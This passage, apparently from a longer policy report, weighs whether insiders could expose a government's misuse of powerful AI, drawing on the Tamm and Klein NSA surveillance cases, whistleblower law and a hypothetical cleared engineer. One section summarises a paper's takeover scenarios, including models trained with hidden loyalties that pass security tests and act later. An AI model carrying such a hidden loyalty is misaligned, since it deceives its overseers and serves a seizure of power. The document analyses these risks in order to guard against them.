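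If the government nationalized a laboratory and hired its researchers, they would lose the protections for contractors' staff, including the right to take a retaliation claim to a jury. Those at a civilian agency outside the intelligence community would gain the right to complain to the Office of Special Counsel. If the government instead controlled the laboratory through contracts, as Aschenbrenner and the Commission expect, the researchers would keep the contractor protections unless they worked for an intelligence agency.

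## Could insiders still expose a state's misuse of powerful AI?

Insiders could still expose a state's misuse of powerful AI, but fewer of them would know about it, and a cleared insider who went to the press would risk prison. The best lawful route is usually through an inspector general to the congressional intelligence committees. That route works poorly if the officials who control it are taking part in the abuse.

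### Why fewer people would know

Governments that abuse their power have needed many people to help them, and any of those people can disclose the abuse or refuse to take part. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

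Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- **Replacing people.** A head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so he no longer needs anyone's support.
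- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone trains a model to serve him secretly. It passes its security tests and behaves normally until it has a chance to act. If AI systems do the research on later models, they could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design before anyone else can respond.

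Each of these removes different witnesses. The first removes the need for soldiers and clerks. If the model has a hidden loyalty, thousands of people might use it every day while only the few who trained it know what it is for. With exclusive access, even the project's other researchers might not know what its leaders are asking the best model to do.

The chance that someone exposes an abuse depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 99 percent for 500 people but only 18 percent for 20. If secrecy laws cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, those figures fall to 39 percent and 2 percent. In practice, people do not decide independently, and leaders can choose helpers for their loyalty, so the true chance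 for a small group may be even lower.

The paper's scenarios mostly assume AI that outperforms people at the relevant work. Surveillance requires much less capable AI, because current models can already read and summarize messages far faster than analysts can. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* quotes a November 2026 letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups warned that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyze Americans' data.

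AI also creates some new witnesses, such as the engineers who maintain a model and the cloud staff who run its computers. AI systems can keep detailed logs of officials' requests. A model might refuse an illegal request, though the Pentagon has sought a tool that rarely refuses. These checks are weaker than a large workforce because the people in charge can restrict access to the logs and retrain the model.

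*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that companies set rules against using models to seize power, audit the models for hidden loyalties and share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups. It proposes that governments set principles for official use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. It also advises against centralizing AI development in one project unless other risks make this necessary.

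Sharing a powerful model more widely is one safeguard against misuse, but it also makes the model easier to steal, so officials will be tempted to reject it on security grounds. The other safeguards depend on someone noticing a violation and being able to report it. For example, a rule against using a model for partisan purposes has little effect if the only engineer who reads the logs cannot lawfully tell anyone independent what she found.

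### Two witnesses to warrantless surveillance

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some communications in the United States without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required. Thomas Tamm and Mark Klein each saw one part of the surveillance.

Tamm was a cleared Justice Department lawyer in the office that applied to the surveillance court for warrants. He noticed that, for one group of cases, only the Attorney General could sign the applications and only one judge could review them. Nobody had told Tamm what "the program" was, but he inferred that the evidence behind the applications came from illegal surveillance. In spring 2004 he called the *New York Times* reporter Eric Lichtblau from a payphone, according to The Intercept's *DOJ whistleblower slapped with ethics charges*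 (2016).

The *Times* published its story in December 2005, after holding it for about a year at the administration's request, and won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting. Eighteen armed FBI agents raided Tamm's house in 2007. Officials pressed him to plead guilty to felonies, and he had to borrow money for his legal fees. The government decided in 2011 not to prosecute him, according to POGO's *More Troubles for Whistleblower Thomas Tamm*.

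Tamm then faced professional discipline. ABA Journal's *DC lawyer ethics board investigating Bush-era DOJ lawyer who leaked info* reports that he was also charged with not referring the suspected law-breaking to his superiors, but POGO says his superiors had brushed off his concerns. In August 2016 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals publicly censured him, in *In re Thomas M. Tamm*, for revealing the confidences of his client, the Justice Department. The disciplinary committee had considered it mitigating that he disclosed little, took no money and wanted only to make the government obey the law.

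Klein was an AT&T technician in San Francisco and had no clearance. He worked on the circuits that connected AT&T's network to the rest of the internet. Optical splitters copied all the traffic on those circuits and sent the copy into Room 641A, which only workers with National Security Agency clearances could enter. Klein knew a colleague who could go in, but never saw for himself what the equipment there did with the data.

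He had already retired when the *Times* story appeared and he realized he had seen how the surveillance worked. On January 20, 2006, he walked into the office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. EFF says he brought more than a hundred pages of AT&T diagrams and tables, and also informed major news outlets, congressional staff and at least two senators.

EFF filed Klein's statement and the documents in a lawsuit against AT&T that March. Cohn writes in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that when she, as EFF's legal director, told the Justice Department about the documents, a government lawyer replied that they might be classified even without markings, and that if so, it was illegal for her to have them. The documents had to be sent to Washington page by page over a secure fax machine. AT&T threatened to sue Klein but did not, and prosecutors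 appear never to have charged him.

### What the disclosures changed

In January 2007 the government put the wiretapping under the surveillance court's supervision. Congress then codified key parts of the Bush program in the FISA Amendments Act of 2008 (WSOC-TV, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*). Section 702 of the Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, under rules that the court approves each year. The Act also required court orders for targeting Americans abroad.

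In June 2006, the judge refused to dismiss the suit against AT&T, even though the government argued that it would reveal state secrets, according to EFF. The 2008 Act then gave the telephone companies immunity for what they had already done, and the judge dismissed the case in 2009, as heise online's *Wiring up Big Brother ... and fight* reports. In 2022, the Supreme Court declined to revive a related suit against the agency.

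Tamm and Klein therefore helped replace secret presidential surveillance with a public statute, but they did not end the surveillance. FBI analysts have since improperly searched Section 702 data for information about racial justice protests, the Capitol riot and political figures. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, though a court approval from March lets collection continue for a year. By November 18, Congress had not decided whether to renew it through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

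The history supports only part of the cooperation argument, because a larger workforce makes exposure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Both men learned of the surveillance because it needed ordinary workers. An agency might now have a model draft the warrant applications that made Tamm suspicious, but it would probably still need a technician to connect the circuits. But many others knew and said nothing useful. Cohn recalls that friends in the industry had hinted for years at massive surveillance, but none would go on the record or provide documents.

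### Example: a model turned on the opposition

An engineer with a security clearance works for an AI company that has a contract with an intelligence agency to analyze foreign propaganda. While tracing a fault, she reads the model's logs, which are marked Secret. She learns that someone in the agency director's office has been using the model to compile files on opposition campaign workers, protest organizers and journalists, and to rank these people by how easily the government could discredit them.

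She cannot see who approved this or why, and one organizer might be the subject of a genuine counterintelligence investigation. But to be protected, she only needs to reasonably believe that the logs show a violation of law.

| Whom she tells | Likely protection | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A manager with access to the logs | Retaliation is illegal, but she cannot sue over it | No crime; he may alert the agency, which can suspend her clearance |
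| The intelligence community's inspector general | Same | No crime if she reports securely to cleared staff |
| The intelligence committees, through the inspector general | Same | No crime if she follows the security instructions; possibly a long delay |
| A member of Congress directly | Disputed | Officials could treat it as an unauthorized disclosure |
| A court, through the targets' lawyers | None | Prosecution for giving secrets to people without access |
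| A newspaper | None | Up to ten years in prison per count, and the loss of her clearance and job |

An insider's manager can help only if the company is willing to confront the government, its customer. The company has good reason not to, since the government can end its contracts.

**The inspector general** is her best choice. Illegal spying on political opponents is plainly more than a policy disagreement, so it should count as an "urgent concern" and reach the committees if the inspector general finds it credible. The intelligence community's inspector general does not work for the agency director she suspects. But if the agency punishes her, that director has the final say on any remedy.

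**Congress** will be more useful from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, has promised "aggressive" oversight, according to Banner and Backbone. President Trump's November order on congressional requests probably does not cover a report the insider makes on her own initiative. Taking the logs straight to Himes would still be legally risky for her.

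**A court** can stop the program, but the people in the files would have to sue, and they probably don't know about it. Even if they suspected it, they would need proof. In 2007 an appeals court threw out a challenge to the Bush program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them. The engineer has that kind of proof but cannot lawfully give it to them. Klein could put his documents before a judge because he had never had a clearance and they were AT&T's own papers. Even if the engineer planned to file her documents under seal, she could not lawfully give them to an uncleared lawyer first.

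**A newspaper** could inform the public fastest, but going to one would put her at the greatest risk. The program's illegality would not be a defense, though she would be somewhat safer describing the files in general terms than handing over the logs.

If her company worked for a civilian agency with no intelligence role and had no intelligence contracts, she would be in a stronger position after making the same report to an inspector general. She could eventually take a retaliation claim to a jury. Going to the newspaper would carry much the same risk.

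### If the overseers are part of the problem

Opponents of leaking point out that insiders can be wrong. Tamm inferred illegality from an unusual signature rule, and Klein saw cables enter a room he could not inspect. Both were broadly right, but the engineer might be looking at a lawful investigation or a test with invented requests. Even if senior officials are corrupt, she could still misread what she sees. That risk is a good reason for someone else to check her evidence before the public sees it, but it does not justify leaving the check to the people she accuses.

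Disclosures can also help adversaries. The Bush administration persuaded the *Times* to delay its story partly by arguing that terrorists would change how they communicated. That concern applies to technical details no matter who is in charge, but it is much weaker for the bare fact that an agency is using AI against domestic opponents, since a foreign spy can do little with it. If the overseers are implicated, officials have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

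A more basic objection is that voters elect people to oversee secret programs, and an engineer has no mandate to overrule them. This is persuasive when the overseers are independent and can act on what they learn. The Bush administration briefed a few congressional leaders on the program, including Senator Jay Rockefeller. In July 2003, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. Secrecy had left him almost powerless, even though he had no part in any wrongdoing.

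A 2026 dispute shows that this oversight can detect problems without a leak, but that the public may not learn what it found. In March the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the safeguards that a 2024 law requires. The administration had not released the ruling by October 27, 44 days after the legal deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Two Democratic senators accused the administration of hiding "serious abuses" while Congress debated renewal.

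The objection holds if someone with the power to act is both independent and informed. A President can dismiss an inspector general and direct an agency head, but he cannot dismiss a judge or a committee chair from the opposition party. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the government to take much tighter control of frontier AI for real security reasons. He wants power over it divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the President and Congress, and between the government and outside groups. That would give the engineer someone to tell who does not answer to the people she suspects, though it would help much less if that person had no access to classified information.

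An insider can refuse to take part or resign without disclosing anything. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting Attorney General, refused to certify that President Bush's warrantless surveillance program was legal. He and other senior officials, including the FBI director, prepared to resign. Bush changed part of the program, but the warrantless wiretapping continued, and the public heard Comey's account only in 2007.

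Refusal works best when the people in charge need the person who refuses, and it can work even if they are guilty of the abuse. Comey's signature mattered, and the threatened resignations would have caused a scandal in an election year. An engineer has less leverage if a colleague or a model can take over her work. Resigning keeps her from helping with the abuse, but if she leaves without reporting it, an inspector general may lose the only witness willing to speak.
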